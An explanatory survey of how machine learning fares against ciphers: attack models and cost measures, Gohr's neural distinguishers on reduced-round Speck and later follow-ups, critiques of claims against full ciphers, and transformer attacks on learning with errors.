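# Measuring what machine learning can and cannot do against modern ciphers

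## What counts as breaking a cipher, and how the cost is measured

Cryptography is the study of methods that keep data secret and reveal whether anyone has altered it. Cryptanalysis is the search for ways to defeat these methods with less work than trying every key. Much of this work is public, because people trust a cipher mainly when it has survived published attacks.

Machine learning is used against ciphers in two ways. A researcher can train a neural network to find statistical patterns in encrypted data, or in measurements of a device while it encrypts. More recently, language models have taken on the researcher's job. A model is given papers, code and a computer, and it looks for a weakness, writes an attack and tests it. Both kinds of result are described in the terms of cryptanalysis, where "attack" and "broken" have technical meanings that most general readers wouldn't expect. For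 example, an attack that takes 2^99 operations can count as a success.

### Keys, rounds and the main kinds of scheme

A cipher is a public procedure that uses a key, a secret string of bits, to turn readable text (the plaintext) into ciphertext and back. Cryptographers assume that the attacker knows everything about the procedure except the key. The attacker can always try every key, which for a 128-bit key takes up to 2^128 attempts, or about 3.4 × 10^38. Any other attack is of interest only if it takes less work than that.

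The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which the US government adopted in 2001, is a block cipher, which encrypts data 16 bytes at a time. It repeats a short sequence of steps called a round. Each round replaces every byte with another from a fixed table, mixes the bytes together and combines the result with material derived from the key. A single round hides very little, so AES-128, the version with a 128-bit key, runs ten. ChaCha, a stream cipher common in web traffic, runs twenty rounds to produce a long random-looking sequence that the sender combines with the message. A reduced-round cipher is the same cipher with fewer rounds. Cryptanalysts study these weakened versions because they can find almost nothing to exploit in the full ones.

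Two people who use AES must already share a key. Public-key encryption removes that requirement. Kearns and Valiant explain it in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* (1989, published in full in 1994) using two correspondents, Alice and Bob. Alice publishes a function that anyone can compute and keeps secret a piece of "trapdoor" information, without which nobody can invert the function in reasonable time. Bob applies the function to his message, and only Alice can recover the message from the result. In a digital signature scheme, only Alice can sign, anyone can check her signature, and an attacker wins by forging one. Hash functions usually have no key. They condense a file of any length into a short fingerprint, and the attacker usually tries to find a collision, which is two different files with the same fingerprint.

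### What the attacker may do, and what she wins

An attack is hard to evaluate without knowing what the attacker could see and request. In a ciphertext-only attack, the attacker has only intercepted ciphertexts. In a known-plaintext attack, she also has the plaintexts of some of them, which often happens because many files begin predictably. In a chosen-plaintext attack, she can choose plaintexts and see them encrypted under the unknown key. In a chosen-ciphertext attack, she can also have ciphertexts decrypted, except for the one she is trying to read.

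Whether a scheme is safe can depend on what the attacker is assumed to be able to do. Rivest's 1991 survey, *Cryptography and Machine Learning*, gives the example of a signature scheme by Michael Rabin. For an attacker who knows only the public key, forging a signature is provably as hard as factoring a large number. But an attacker who can persuade the signer to sign a few specially constructed messages can work out the factors and then forge any signature. For ciphers like AES, cryptanalysts mostly assume that the attacker can choose plaintexts and see them encrypted, according to *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), a report by the AI company Anthropic. Designers want to assume this much access because a cipher that resists such an attacker will also resist one who can only eavesdrop.

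Cryptographers write such conditions as a security game, a formal contest in which a challenger holds the secrets, answers only permitted questions and checks the attacker's final answer. In some games, the attacker must find something that is very unlikely to be guessed, such as a 128-bit key. In others, the attacker must say which of two messages a ciphertext contains, and guessing succeeds half the time. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026), a collection of attack tasks for language models, therefore requires at least 17 wins out of 20 in these games, which guessing alone would achieve in about one in a thousand sets of 20.

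The weakest kind of success is a distinguisher, a test that tells a cipher's output from random data better than guessing does. It doesn't reveal messages or the key. Key recovery is much stronger, but an attacker can use a distinguisher to achieve it, as Feng, Luo and colleagues describe in *Improved Differential Cryptanalysis on SPECK Using Plaintext Structures*. Speck is a family of small ciphers that researchers at the US National Security Agency designed in 2013. The attacker encrypts pairs of plaintexts that differ in a fixed way and tracks how the difference changes. An ideal cipher doesn't noticeably favour any outcome, but a weakened one produces some particular difference too often after a certain number of rounds, and this excess serves as the distinguisher. To get the key, the attacker lets the cipher run a few rounds further, guesses the key material for those extra rounds, undoes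 them and looks for the excess again. It shows up if the guess is right but generally not otherwise. On Speck-32/64, the smallest member of the family, one standard version of this method recovers the key for five more rounds than the distinguisher covers.

Rivest points out that approximate knowledge of a cipher is normally useless, because the functions involved have no good approximations. Decrypting with a key that has one wrong bit produces rubbish. A neural network that is right most of the time is valuable for recognising faces, but against a cipher it is useful only if it feeds a procedure that recovers the exact key, or if the security game in question already counts a small advantage as a win.

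### Time, data and memory

Published attacks are measured by the time, data and memory they require, each written as a power of two. Time is the number of operations, usually counted in encryptions. Data is the number of plaintexts or ciphertexts the attacker must obtain, and memory is the amount of storage the attacker needs. Adding one to the exponent doubles the requirement, and adding ten multiplies it by about a thousand.

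Published attack complexities are less precise than their decimals suggest, because researchers count time and memory differently. Flórez-Gutiérrez and Todo (2025), in *Improved Cryptanalysis of ChaCha*, count one table lookup as one encryption. Wu, Li and Wang, in *Improved Linear Key Recovery Attacks on PRESENT*, measure memory in registers, while Feng and colleagues use bytes for at least some of their attacks. A difference of one or two in the exponent may therefore come only from the counting method. Attackers can also trade one resource for another. A meet-in-the-middle attack, for instance, computes forward from the plaintext and backward from the ciphertext, and saves time by looking up the meeting point in a very large stored table.

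An attacker can buy more computing time and memory, but can't easily buy more data. The victim's machine has to encrypt all the plaintexts under the same key before the victim changes the key.

Take an attack on seven-round AES-128 that needs 2^105 chosen plaintexts. Nasr and Carlini, two researchers at Anthropic, started from such an attack in 2026 and, with a language model, brought its time down from 2^99 to about 2^89. Each plaintext is a block of 16 bytes, so the data comes to

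2^105 × 16 ≈ 6.5 × 10^32 bytes.

Suppose the victim owns a machine that performs 10^18 encryptions a second, on the order of a billion modern processor cores doing nothing else. Producing the ciphertexts takes

2^105 ÷ 10^18 ≈ 4.1 × 10^13 seconds, or about 1.3 million years.

On the same machine, 2^99 operations take about 20,000 years and 2^89 operations about 20 years. That is roughly a thousandfold improvement, but the attack is hardly any closer to being practical because it still needs the same amount of data. Storing and transmitting that data is an even bigger obstacle than the computation. *An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026) estimates that just streaming the blocks at one terabyte a second would take roughly 20 trillion years. Even then, the attack would only recover the key to a version of AES with three rounds removed, which nobody uses.

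### Security margin

Those missing rounds are the security margin. Aumasson (2019), in *Too Much Crypto*, defines it as the gap between the highest number of rounds that cryptanalysts have reached and the number that the designers specify. Fluri and colleagues compiled a list of the best known attacks for their benchmark, and for two of the ciphers the specialist literature goes slightly further than their list. Flórez-Gutiérrez and Todo reach 7.5 rounds of ChaCha, at a cost of 2^250.2 operations that later attacks have lowered, and Biryukov, Cardoso dos Santos and colleagues (2022), in *Meet-in-the-Filter and Dynamic Counting with Applications to Speck*, reach 15 rounds of Speck-32/64. The table lists leading attacks published before July 2026, with ChaCha at seven rounds:

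| Cipher | Rounds attacked | Data | Time | Memory | Trying every key | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES-128 | 7 of 10 | 2^97 | 2^99 | 2^98 | 2^128 | Fluri and colleagues |
| ChaCha | 7 of 20 | 2^127.7 | 2^148.2 | not given | 2^256 | Flórez-Gutiérrez and Todo |
| Present-80 | 29 of 31 | 2^63.93 | 2^78.87 | 2^71 | 2^80 | Wu and colleagues |
| Speck-32/64 | 14 of 22 | 2^30.26 | 2^60.58 | 2^36 | 2^64 | Feng and colleagues |
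| Speck-32/64 | 15 of 22 | 2^31.39 | 2^62.25 | not given | 2^64 | Biryukov and colleagues |

The AES row shows less data than the worked example because attacks on seven-round AES balance time, data and memory differently. In *Improved Key Recovery Attacks on Reduced-Round AES in the Single-Key Setting*, Derbez, Fouque and Jean reported an attack in 2013 with all three below 2^100. Nasr and Carlini credit the same paper with the version that uses 2^105 plaintexts. The table leaves out biclique attacks, which cover all ten rounds of AES-128 but are essentially a slightly faster search through every key, taking around 2^126 steps.

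The best attack on Present, a cipher for very small devices, covers 29 of its 31 rounds, but the round count alone makes the cipher look weaker than it is. The attack succeeds just over 51% of the time. Searching 51% of the keys would take about 2^79.03 trials, and the attack saves only about a tenth of that work. It also requires the encryptions of about 95% of all possible 64-bit blocks, and an attacker who had those could already decrypt most traffic by looking it up.

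Speck-32/64 has a respectable margin of seven rounds, but its key has only 64 bits. The imaginary machine from the worked example would try all 2^64 keys in 18 seconds, and adding rounds would not help. DES, the US standard before AES, also had too short a key. *Cryptographic competitions* (2020) lists its key size as exploitable and adds that years of denials delayed stronger ciphers for decades.

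Adding rounds increases the data an attack needs, as the data column shows. The 15-round attack on Speck-32/64 depends on a pattern that appears with probability 2^-30.39. It needs 2^31.39 plaintexts, twice the inverse of that probability, because every trial uses a pair. The cipher has only 2^32 different blocks, and another round makes such a pattern rarer, so the attacker soon runs out of plaintexts to request. The number of operations can also rise very steeply. Fluri and colleagues put the best attacks on AES at about 2^16 operations for five rounds, 2^40 for six and 2^100 for seven, so progress on seven rounds is a poor guide to how well eight will resist attack.

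Cryptographers call a scheme "broken" when somebody finds an attack that takes fewer operations than the designers claimed, whether or not anyone could run it. For example, an attack of 2^90 operations breaks a scheme that claims 128 bits of security, meaning that an attack should take 2^128 operations. Such an attack is theoretical, whereas a practical attack is one that somebody has run to completion on existing computers, or plainly could. Biryukov and colleagues have a practical attack on 11 rounds of Speck-32/64, which recovers the key in seconds, and a theoretical attack on 15 rounds.

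Cryptographers have good reasons to count an attack as a break before it is practical. Standards are built into hardware and protocols that take years to replace, and an eavesdropper can record traffic today and decrypt it after a later advance. Attacks also improve, sometimes quickly. The best attack on seven rounds of ChaCha had a time complexity of 2^189.7 in 2024 and 2^148.2 a year later. In August 2026, *Enhanced Differential-Linear Cryptanalysis of ChaCha Based on Bit Puncturing* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) lowered this to 2^142.08 and presented an attack on 7.5 rounds with a time complexity of 2^242.02.

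Aumasson thinks the caution has gone too far. In a text last revised in July 2026, he argues that designers sensibly start with wide security margins but almost never revisit them, so AES, ChaCha and other ciphers run more rounds than they need. He proposes variants up to 150% faster, and distinguishes attacks that improve academic records from those that plausibly affect real systems. The ChaCha figures give some support to both the cautious view and Aumasson's. The work needed for the attack fell by a factor of more than 2^47 in about two years, but it is still thousands of times more than trying every AES-128 key.

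Theorists often measure security differently, by letting the key length n grow and asking whether the attacker's work must grow faster than every polynomial in n, such as n^2 or n^10. Most proofs in the field use this asymptotic approach, but it doesn't apply to AES-128, whose key length is fixed, and it can mislead about any scheme at the size people use. At n = 256, a "polynomial" attack of n^10 steps takes 2^80 steps, while an "exponential" attack of 2^(n/10) steps takes about 2^26, which a laptop can finish in seconds. Concrete security measures how many operations an attack takes at the parameters in use, which makes it better for judging whether a result threatens anybody.

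### Where a system can fail

A system can be weak even if its cipher is strong. The weakness may be in the design, the specification, the code, the device or the protocol, and its location determines who has to fix what.

A design flaw is present in every correct implementation, and fixing it requires replacing or redesigning the scheme. According to Anthropic, SIKE, a candidate in the US competition for post-quantum cryptography (public-key schemes meant to resist quantum computers), had a flaw that made it completely breakable in an hour on a laptop. A specification can also be flawed because it leaves something out. The specification for LIMA, another candidate in that competition, never requires programs to reject an alternative encoding of the same number, so software that follows it faithfully can accept a tampered ciphertext. Fluri and colleagues distinguish such omissions from bugs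 in code, where the program contradicts a clear specification. In the reference code of the hash function Twister, for example, a pointer error skips whole blocks of the message. A patch can fix that error without changing the design.

A device running a cipher can leak information about the key through its timing or power use, and such leaks are called side channels. Many AES programs look up values in a table at positions that depend on the key, and the time a lookup takes can reveal the position. *Cryptographic competitions* reports that people wrongly declared these lookups safe from timing attacks, and that the mistake still causes security problems. The classic protocol failure is WEP, the first encryption standard for Wi-Fi. It varied its key with a public value of only 24 bits, so a busy network soon encrypted two messages with the same random-looking sequence. An eavesdropper could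 then cancel out the sequence by combining the two messages.

A headline that an AI "broke encryption" could refer to any of these. Errors in code are probably the most common and usually the quickest to repair. A flaw in a widely used design is far rarer, but it weakens every system built on that design.

### Ciphers as learning problems

There is an older theoretical reason to doubt that machine learning can learn to break a good cipher. Rivest called machine learning and cryptanalysis "sister fields" and matched concepts in one to concepts in the other. The secret key corresponds to the unknown function that a learner is trying to identify, and the set of all keys corresponds to the class of functions it might be. A chosen-plaintext attack corresponds to what learning theorists call membership queries, in which the learner picks inputs and sees the function's outputs.

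In the 1980s, Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali showed how to build functions with short keys that no efficient algorithm can tell from random functions, even when the algorithm chooses the inputs. Their construction assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute and hard to invert. An efficient learner that predicted the output of such a keyed function noticeably better than chance could tell it from a random one, so a secure cipher is by definition one that no efficient learner can predict.

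Kearns and Valiant applied the idea to public-key encryption by treating Eve, the eavesdropper, as a learning algorithm. Eve can make as many training examples as she likes. She picks a message x and computes Alice's public function f(x), and the pair is an example of the inverse function, which decrypts. Alice can compute the inverse quickly with her trapdoor, so a compact model of it exists. If the scheme is secure, Eve cannot find that model efficiently. From this they proved that an efficient general method for learning even quite simple classes of functions, such as Boolean formulae or a simplified kind of shallow neural network, could be used to break RSA, the best-known public-key scheme, even if the method did only slightly better than guessing.

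These theorems offer less protection than they may seem to. They are asymptotic, and they concern learners that must succeed on every function in a class, whatever the distribution of examples. They do not predict how a particular network will do on five rounds of a particular cipher, and Rivest thought that positive results from learning theory might apply to relatively simple ciphers. They also cover only learning from inputs and outputs, not from a chip's power use. Most importantly, they assume that one-way functions exist, which nobody has proved. No cipher in wide use has a proof of security in this sense. (The one-time pad has one, but it needs a random key as long as everything it encrypts.) Confidence in AES rests on a quarter of a century of failed attempts to break it.

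Some newer schemes are built on a learning problem. In learning with errors (LWE), the secret is a list of whole numbers s, which the attacker has to recover from many equations of the form b = a·s + e (mod q). She knows a, b and q, but not the small random error e. School algebra would solve the system if there were no errors, but the best general methods for solving it with errors search for short vectors in a lattice, a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions.

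## Neural networks trained on weakened block ciphers

Learning theory does not settle whether a network can find patterns in a cipher with most of its rounds removed, and until 2019 few cryptographers expected much from trying. Bruce Schneier argued in *Applied Cryptography*, a standard textbook, that neural networks need structure to learn from and would find little in ciphers, whose output looks random. In *Using AI for Block Cipher Cryptanalysis* (2019), Aron Gohr, who worked at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, quoted this argument on a slide and then described a counterexample. He targeted Speck-32/64, which encrypts 32 bits at a time, cut from 22 rounds to between five and eight.

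### Gohr's experiment

Gohr generated ten million pairs of ciphertexts, each pair under its own random key. In half of the pairs, the two plaintexts differed only in one bit, which was the same bit every time. In the other half, the plaintexts were unrelated. The network received only the 64 bits of ciphertext in each pair and returned a score between 0 and 1. A score of 0.5 or more counted as "real", meaning that the plaintexts differed in the chosen bit. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

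The network was small, with about 100,000 adjustable parameters. It took in the 64 bits as four rows of 16, matching the way Speck splits each block into two 16-bit halves. Gohr used a million other pairs to pick the best version of the network, then measured its accuracy on several fresh sets of a million. *SoK*, a 2024 review of the field by Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues, presents this procedure as an example to follow, because a network can memorise its training data and appear to have learned much more than it has.

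A few minutes of training on a gaming graphics card were enough to beat the conventional test on up to seven rounds of the cipher. Ordinary training failed at eight rounds, so Gohr first trained the network on an easier task, spotting the difference most likely to arise partway through the cipher, and then retrained it on all eight rounds with far more examples.

The conventional test uses a table that lists how likely each possible difference between the two ciphertexts is after a given number of rounds. Speck-32/64 has such small blocks that Gohr could compute the whole table, about four billion entries. The test counts a pair as real if its difference is likelier than it would be for random data. Two years later, Benamira, Gerault and colleagues, in *A Deeper Look at Machine Learning-Based Cryptanalysis*, added a better test that also works without a network. The accuracies compare as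 follows:

| Rounds (of 22) | Difference table | Gohr's network | Test by Benamira and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91.1% | 92.9% | 93.0% |
| 6 | 75.8% | 78.8% | 78.8% |
| 7 | 59.1% | 61.6% | 60.3% |
| 8 | 51.2% | 51.4% | not given |

The network beat a complete difference table, which surprised people in the field, but only by two or three percentage points. At eight rounds the lead is 0.2 points, with a margin of error of 0.1. The drop in accuracy with each added round matters more for the security of the real cipher. The network is 11.6 points better than guessing at seven rounds but only 1.4 points better at eight, and the full cipher has fourteen more rounds.

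### From a distinguisher to a key

Gohr then used the network as the distinguisher in a standard key recovery, guessing the key material for one final round. He ran a nine-round attack 1,000 times with the network and 1,000 times with the difference table, using 64 chosen-plaintext pairs each time. The key material for one round of Speck-32/64 has 16 bits, so there are 65,536 candidates to rank. The right candidate came first in 36% of the runs with the network and 13% of the runs with the table. On average, 52 other candidates ranked above it with the network, compared with about 264 with the table.

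His main attack covers 11 rounds. The first round adds no difficulty, because Speck doesn't mix in key material until after that round's only hard-to-predict step. A conventional two-round pattern then sometimes produces the one-bit difference the network was trained on. The network covers the next seven rounds, and the attacker guesses the key for the last one.

A network that classifies seven-round pairs correctly 62% of the time is too weak to judge a key guess from one pair. Gohr therefore used "neutral bits", plaintext bits that an attacker can flip without affecting whether a pair follows the two-round pattern. Flipping them turns one pair that follows the pattern into a batch of pairs that do, and the attacker adds up their scores. Gohr also avoided trying every candidate key. A guess with only a few wrong bits scores recognisably differently from one that is wrong everywhere, so the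 program can use the scores to choose which bits to change next.

The attack took 15 minutes on average on one thread of a desktop processor. Gohr estimated that an ordinary key search tests about 2^28 keys a second, so 15 minutes is equivalent to roughly 2^38 encryptions. The best earlier attack on 11 rounds, by Itai Dinur in 2014, took about 2^46 encryptions with a similar amount of data. Gohr estimated the improvement at a factor of about 200.

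Gohr himself chose the input difference, designed the attack and supplied the two-round pattern, and he described this manual cryptanalysis as crucial. The choice of input difference alone greatly affects accuracy. When Benamira and colleagues trained a network on the difference that starts the most probable five-round path through Speck, which many cryptanalysts would have picked, its accuracy at five rounds was only 75.9%.

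### What the network had learned

If the network used information missing from a complete difference table, it might have found an unknown weakness in Speck. Gohr had already checked that it used more than the difference. He combined both ciphertexts of each real pair with the same random mask, which scrambles their values but leaves their difference unchanged. A test based only on the difference could only guess which pairs were masked. Without retraining, the network distinguished masked from unmasked pairs with 70.7% accuracy at five rounds.

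Benamira and colleagues trained networks on the differences alone. The networks scored 90.6%, 75.4% and 58.3% at five, six and seven rounds, slightly below the table. The advantage of Gohr's network therefore came from the actual ciphertext values.

To see how, they collected the pairs that the network scored most confidently as real and used the true keys to decrypt them by one or two rounds. Certain bits of the difference were nearly always the same at those earlier rounds. One such pattern appears after three rounds in about 88% of real pairs, and the network correctly classified over 99% of the five-round pairs that followed it. It had in effect learned to detect differences from two rounds earlier, when they are less scrambled. The ciphertext values help because they limit what the previous state could have been.

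The researchers then wrote a program that does something similar in explicit steps. It tries all 4,096 settings of the relevant key bits in the last round, undoes that round with each, looks up the resulting difference in a table built from ten million pairs, and averages the probabilities. The program is as accurate as the network at five and six rounds and 1.3 percentage points less accurate at seven. At five rounds the two classify 97.6% of pairs the same way, which suggests that they rely on much the same evidence. For each pair, the program needs about 2^13 one-round decryptions and as many table lookups, while the network needs about 2^17 multiplications.

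Benamira and colleagues concluded that the network was very good at extracting information from a small amount of data, but had not invented a new kind of cryptanalysis. That seems right, although the network deserves some credit for the new program. Cryptanalysts had studied Speck for six years without building such a program, and they built this one after the network had done better than the table.

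Later researchers have also used networks to find patterns that conventional methods can exploit. According to Gerault and colleagues, a 2023 paper extracted explicit rules about how Speck's addition step behaves and used them to strengthen the difference tables. In 2026, cryptanalysts used networks to search Skinny, another cipher for small devices, for integral properties, which are regularities in the combined output of a set of related plaintexts. They then worked out the algebra behind what the networks found. The resulting conventional attack reaches 16 rounds of one version of Skinny, two more than the previous best.

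The method works better on some ciphers than on others. Benamira and colleagues tried it on miniature versions of AES. With a 16-bit block and three rounds, the network scored 61.0% and a simple table 62.3%. With a 32-bit block, the same size as Speck's, the networks learned nothing significant.

### Thirteen and fourteen rounds of Speck, seventeen of Simon

In 2022, *Enhancing Differential-Neural Cryptanalysis*, by Bao, Guo and colleagues, presented the first practical attack on 13 rounds of Speck-32/64. They kept Gohr's kind of network and improved the conventional part of the attack, mainly by finding more neutral bits, which let them put a longer conventional pattern before the network. They also attacked 16 rounds of Simon-32/64, a sister cipher of Speck with 32 rounds. In 2024, *Improving Differential-Neural Cryptanalysis*, by Zhang, Wang and Wang, introduced a larger network and reported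 attacks on 14 rounds of Speck and 17 of Simon. The table lists these attacks alongside conventional ones taken from Zhang, Wang and Wang's comparison. The times for the network attacks include the authors' correction for using graphics cards.

| Cipher and rounds | Attack | Time | Data | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speck, 13 of 22 | Conventional (Biryukov and colleagues) | 2^50.2 | 2^31.1 | 63% |
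| Speck, 13 of 22 | Network (Bao and colleagues) | 2^51.1 | 2^29 | 82%, for half the keys |
| Speck, 13 of 22 | Network (Zhang and colleagues) | 2^45.0 | 2^27 | 34%, for half the keys |
| Speck, 14 of 22 | Conventional (Feng and colleagues) | 2^60.6 | 2^30.3 | 76% |
| Speck, 14 of 22 | Network (Zhang and colleagues) | 2^60.9 | 2^27 | 34%, for half the keys |
| Simon, 16 of 32 | Conventional | 2^26.5 | 2^29.5 | 62% |
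| Simon, 16 of 32 | Network (Zhang and colleagues) | 2^34.9 | 2^21 | 59% |
| Simon, 17 of 32 | Network (Zhang and colleagues) | 2^45.9 | 2^29 | 9% |
| Simon, 18 of 32 | Conventional | 2^46.0 | 2^31.2 | 63% |
| Simon, 21 of 32 | Conventional | 2^55.3 | 2^31.0 | not given |

The 13-round attack on Speck is the strongest result for the networks. It takes about a thirty-fifth of the time of the conventional attack and a seventeenth of the data. If each time is divided by the success rate to allow roughly for failed runs, the network attack is still nearly 20 times faster. It works for only half of all keys, but Bao and colleagues found that a similar restriction applies to some conventional attacks on Speck. The researchers ran the core of the attack 100 times, at about four hours a run. They assumed that four facts about the key were already known and multiplied the resources needed by 16 to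 account for guessing them.

The 14-round figure is much weaker evidence, because nobody ran that attack. Zhang and colleagues estimated its running time by multiplying that of their 13-round attack by about 2^16, to account for guessing one more round's key material. Brute force would succeed just as often by trying 34% of the keys in the half that the attack covers, which would take about 2^61.4 encryptions. The attack saves only around 30% of that work. The conventional 14-round attack takes slightly less computation than theirs, succeeds more than twice as often and needs about one-eighth the work of brute force, although it uses nearly ten times as much data. Conventional cryptanalysis also reaches 15 rounds.

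On Simon, attacks using neural networks cover several fewer rounds than conventional ones. The 17-round neural attack worked in nine runs out of 100. A conventional attack that takes about the same time and less than five times the data covers 18 rounds and succeeds 63% of the time, and other conventional attacks reach 21 rounds. The networks do need less data at 16 rounds, about 2^21 plaintexts instead of 2^29.5.

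Bao and colleagues suggest why a network gains less on Simon. Anyone can undo part of Simon's last round without the key, so the fair comparison for a network on eleven rounds is with a difference table for ten. The networks did slightly worse than those tables. They had apparently learned to undo the part of the round that doesn't need the key, but had learned nothing beyond the distribution of differences.

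### How many pairs went into the answer

Many of the accuracies in this literature are hard to compare, because researchers give their networks different numbers of ciphertext pairs per decision. Suppose a test is right 55% of the time on one pair. Now give it 101 pairs, either all real or all random, and take a majority vote. If the errors are independent, the vote is right about 84% of the time. The test has learned nothing more about the cipher. The expected lead of right votes over wrong ones grows in proportion to the number of pairs n, whereas the random scatter grows only with its square root. For a test that is right with probability p, the chance that the majority is right is approximately

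Φ((2p − 1)√n),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With p = 0.55 and n = 101 this gives Φ(1.0), or 84%. Gohr's eight-round network, at 51.4%, would be right about 61% of the time with 101 pairs and 99.7% with 10,001. Any advantage over guessing, however small, can become near-certainty if the attacker collects enough data.

Benamira and colleagues show the effect on real ciphertexts. Their seven-round accuracy rises from 61.2% with one pair to 80.8% with ten and 99.7% with 100. They present this as a major improvement over Gohr, but they combined the scores of a network that evaluates one pair at a time, and Gohr had already combined scores in his key recovery.

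A network that receives many pairs at once could in principle find relationships between them, which would be an advance. To test for this, researchers have to compare it with a single-pair network whose scores are combined properly. *An Assessment of Differential-Neural Distinguishers* (2022), by Gohr, Leander and Neumann, supplies this baseline, and Zhang and colleagues report it alongside their own results. For seven rounds of Speck and 16 pairs, combining the scores gives 88.3% accuracy, while an earlier network trained on 16 pairs reached only 66.9%. Zhang and colleagues' network reaches 87.6% with the usual amount of training data and 89.6% with 16 times as much. On ten rounds of Simon, their best network and the combined scores both reach 76.1%. The small gain on Speck may come from the additional training data, and Gerault and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet demonstrated that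 networks learn anything from several pairs together.

Researchers continue to work on such inputs, and *Rich Input Representations in Neural Differential Cryptanalysis* (Gholizadeh Shahrbejari and Ebrahimi Atani, 2026) surveys them. Using many pairs in an attack is legitimate if the attack's data complexity includes them. It is misleading only when an accuracy for 64 pairs appears next to an accuracy for one.

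### What held up in six years of follow-up work

By February 2025, 238 publications had cited Gohr's paper. In *Survey*, an update of their earlier review, Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues sorted all of them and examined the 71 that deal with neural distinguishers. They name comparability and scaling as the field's two main problems. Scaling is a problem because the networks are far smaller than modern language models.

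Gohr published his code and trained networks as *deep speck*, and several groups have trained networks that almost match his seven-round accuracy. Gerault and colleagues report that a general-purpose design that doesn't build in Speck's structure also matched his 51.4% accuracy at eight rounds.

The approach also works on other ciphers, but always on a fraction of the rounds. With one pair at a time, the reported accuracy is 51.2% for eight of Present's 31 rounds and 59.3% for ten of the 34 rounds in Speck's largest version. For Ascon, which won a US competition for lightweight ciphers in 2023, the accuracy is 50.7% for four of the 12 rounds in its longest phase.

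Little evidence so far suggests that larger networks would change this for Speck. Zhang and colleagues trained a network with 33,857 parameters to imitate one with 9.6 million, and the smaller network reached 80.5% accuracy on seven rounds with eight pairs, compared with 81.3% for the larger one. This result is weak evidence about very different architectures, which hardly anyone has tried.

Other published results proved unreliable. One group claimed a distinguisher for seven rounds of a variant of the cipher GIFT based on 64.9% accuracy on the training data, but accuracy on unseen data was 50.0%. Another network scored 92% in training and 25% in testing. A third group reported 53% accuracy on five rounds of Speck from only 1,000 test samples, where chance alone produces a deviation of about 1.6 points. According to Gerault and colleagues, most papers give no margins of error.

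Their own review gives 93.9% as the best accuracy for eight rounds of Speck, from a network that receives 64 ciphertexts at a time. That figure may well be an error, because another network in the same table gets 65.0% with 128 ciphertexts, and combined scores from 16 pairs give only 56.0%.

### Claims against full ciphers

Researchers reported long before Gohr, and have occasionally reported since, that neural networks can defeat ciphers with all their rounds. In 2012, Mohammed Alani described a network that learned to decrypt DES from about 2^11 known plaintext-ciphertext pairs, and triple-DES from about 2^12, without finding the key. If this result held in general, it would be far stronger than anything in the later literature. The best network-aided attack on DES that Gerault and colleagues list reaches ten of the cipher's 16 rounds, even with chosen plaintexts.

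A network can seem to decrypt a cipher without having learned anything about it. If the key stays fixed and each block is encrypted separately, equal plaintext blocks always produce equal ciphertext blocks. A network can then memorise the blocks that recur in ordinary files. Gohr ended his talk with a picture encrypted this way, and its outline is still plainly visible. To show that a network has learned to decrypt, researchers would have to test it on random blocks that do not appear in the training data. Alani's result did not establish that ability. Bellini, Hambitzer and Rossi mention a 2018 master's thesis in which Lagerhjelm also tried to decrypt DES with neural networks, but the networks failed to decrypt the text.

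Jaewoo So openly stated a different limitation in a 2020 paper on Simon and Speck. The network recovered keys for the full Simon-32/64 and Speck-32/64, but only when the keys consisted of text characters from a set of 64. Eight such characters allow 2^48 keys instead of 2^64. At Gohr's rate of 2^28 keys a second, a single processor core could try them all in about 12 days, so the restriction alone makes brute force practical.

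Text keys also make it easy to overestimate a network. If the 64 characters are the letters, the digits and two symbols, the first bit of every character is 0, and the second bit is 1 in 52 of the 64. A program could ignore the ciphertext and still get the first bit right every time and the second 81% of the time. Voting over many messages would not improve its accuracy, because it would make the same mistakes on every message encrypted under the same key. Accuracy above 50% on key bits is therefore evidence of an attack only if the keys are uniformly random.

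The most extreme recent claim comes from a peer-reviewed paper that reported distinguishers for all rounds of two small ciphers, GIFT-64 and PRIDE. It reported over 90% accuracy for GIFT-64 and 100% for PRIDE, using a very simple network and about a million samples. Gerault and colleagues reject both results for lack of evidence. Their table also gives a further reason for doubt, because it lists a different group's network that reached only 57.5% on six of GIFT-64's 28 rounds. Real statistical weaknesses fade as rounds are added, as they do in Speck, so near-perfect accuracy on the full cipher more likely comes from a mistake that lets the labels leak into the data. An easy way to look for such a mistake would be to run the same program with random numbers in place of the ciphertexts. If the accuracy stays high, the network isn't detecting anything about the cipher.

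## Neural networks trained on lattice problems

Learning with errors (LWE) looks like a better target for machine learning than a block cipher, because it already has the form of a training set. Each equation b = a·s + e (mod q) is an example with input a and output b, and networks usually tolerate small errors like e in their training data. Since 2022, a group centred on Meta has trained transformers, the kind of network behind modern language models, to predict b from a, and then worked out the secret s from the network's behaviour.

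The main obstacle is the modulus. Ordinary linear regression would recover s without it, but the sum a·s starts again from zero each time it reaches a multiple of q, which hides the simple relationship between a and b. *SALSA* (Wenger, Chen and colleagues, 2022), the first paper of the series, began with an error-free version of the task. Its networks learned nothing useful beyond two dimensions when the entries of s could be any number below q. When the entries were limited to zeros and ones, the networks reached over 99.5% accuracy in four dimensions and over 85% in eight, but real lattice schemes use hundreds of dimensions.

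### How a half-trained network gives away the secret

SALSA gets further than eight dimensions because the attacker doesn't need an accurate network. *Improving ML Attacks on LWE with Data Repetition and Stepwise Regression* (Alfarano, Saxena and colleagues, 2026), the latest paper in the series, explains why for a secret s of zeros and ones. The attacker adds q/2 to one coordinate of a in many inputs and measures how far the network's prediction of b moves on average. If the matching entry of s is 0, the true b stays the same apart from the error, and if the entry is 1, b shifts by q/2. Even a network that predicts b badly may react more to the coordinates that affect b than to the others.

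The attacker can then check the candidate secret against the original samples. Subtracting a·s from b leaves only the small errors if s is right, but values scattered over the whole range if s is wrong. In the SALSA experiments, the standard deviation was 3 for the right secret and about 72 for a wrong one. This check makes a false success very unlikely, so the recoveries are easier to trust than many of the accuracies reported for block ciphers.

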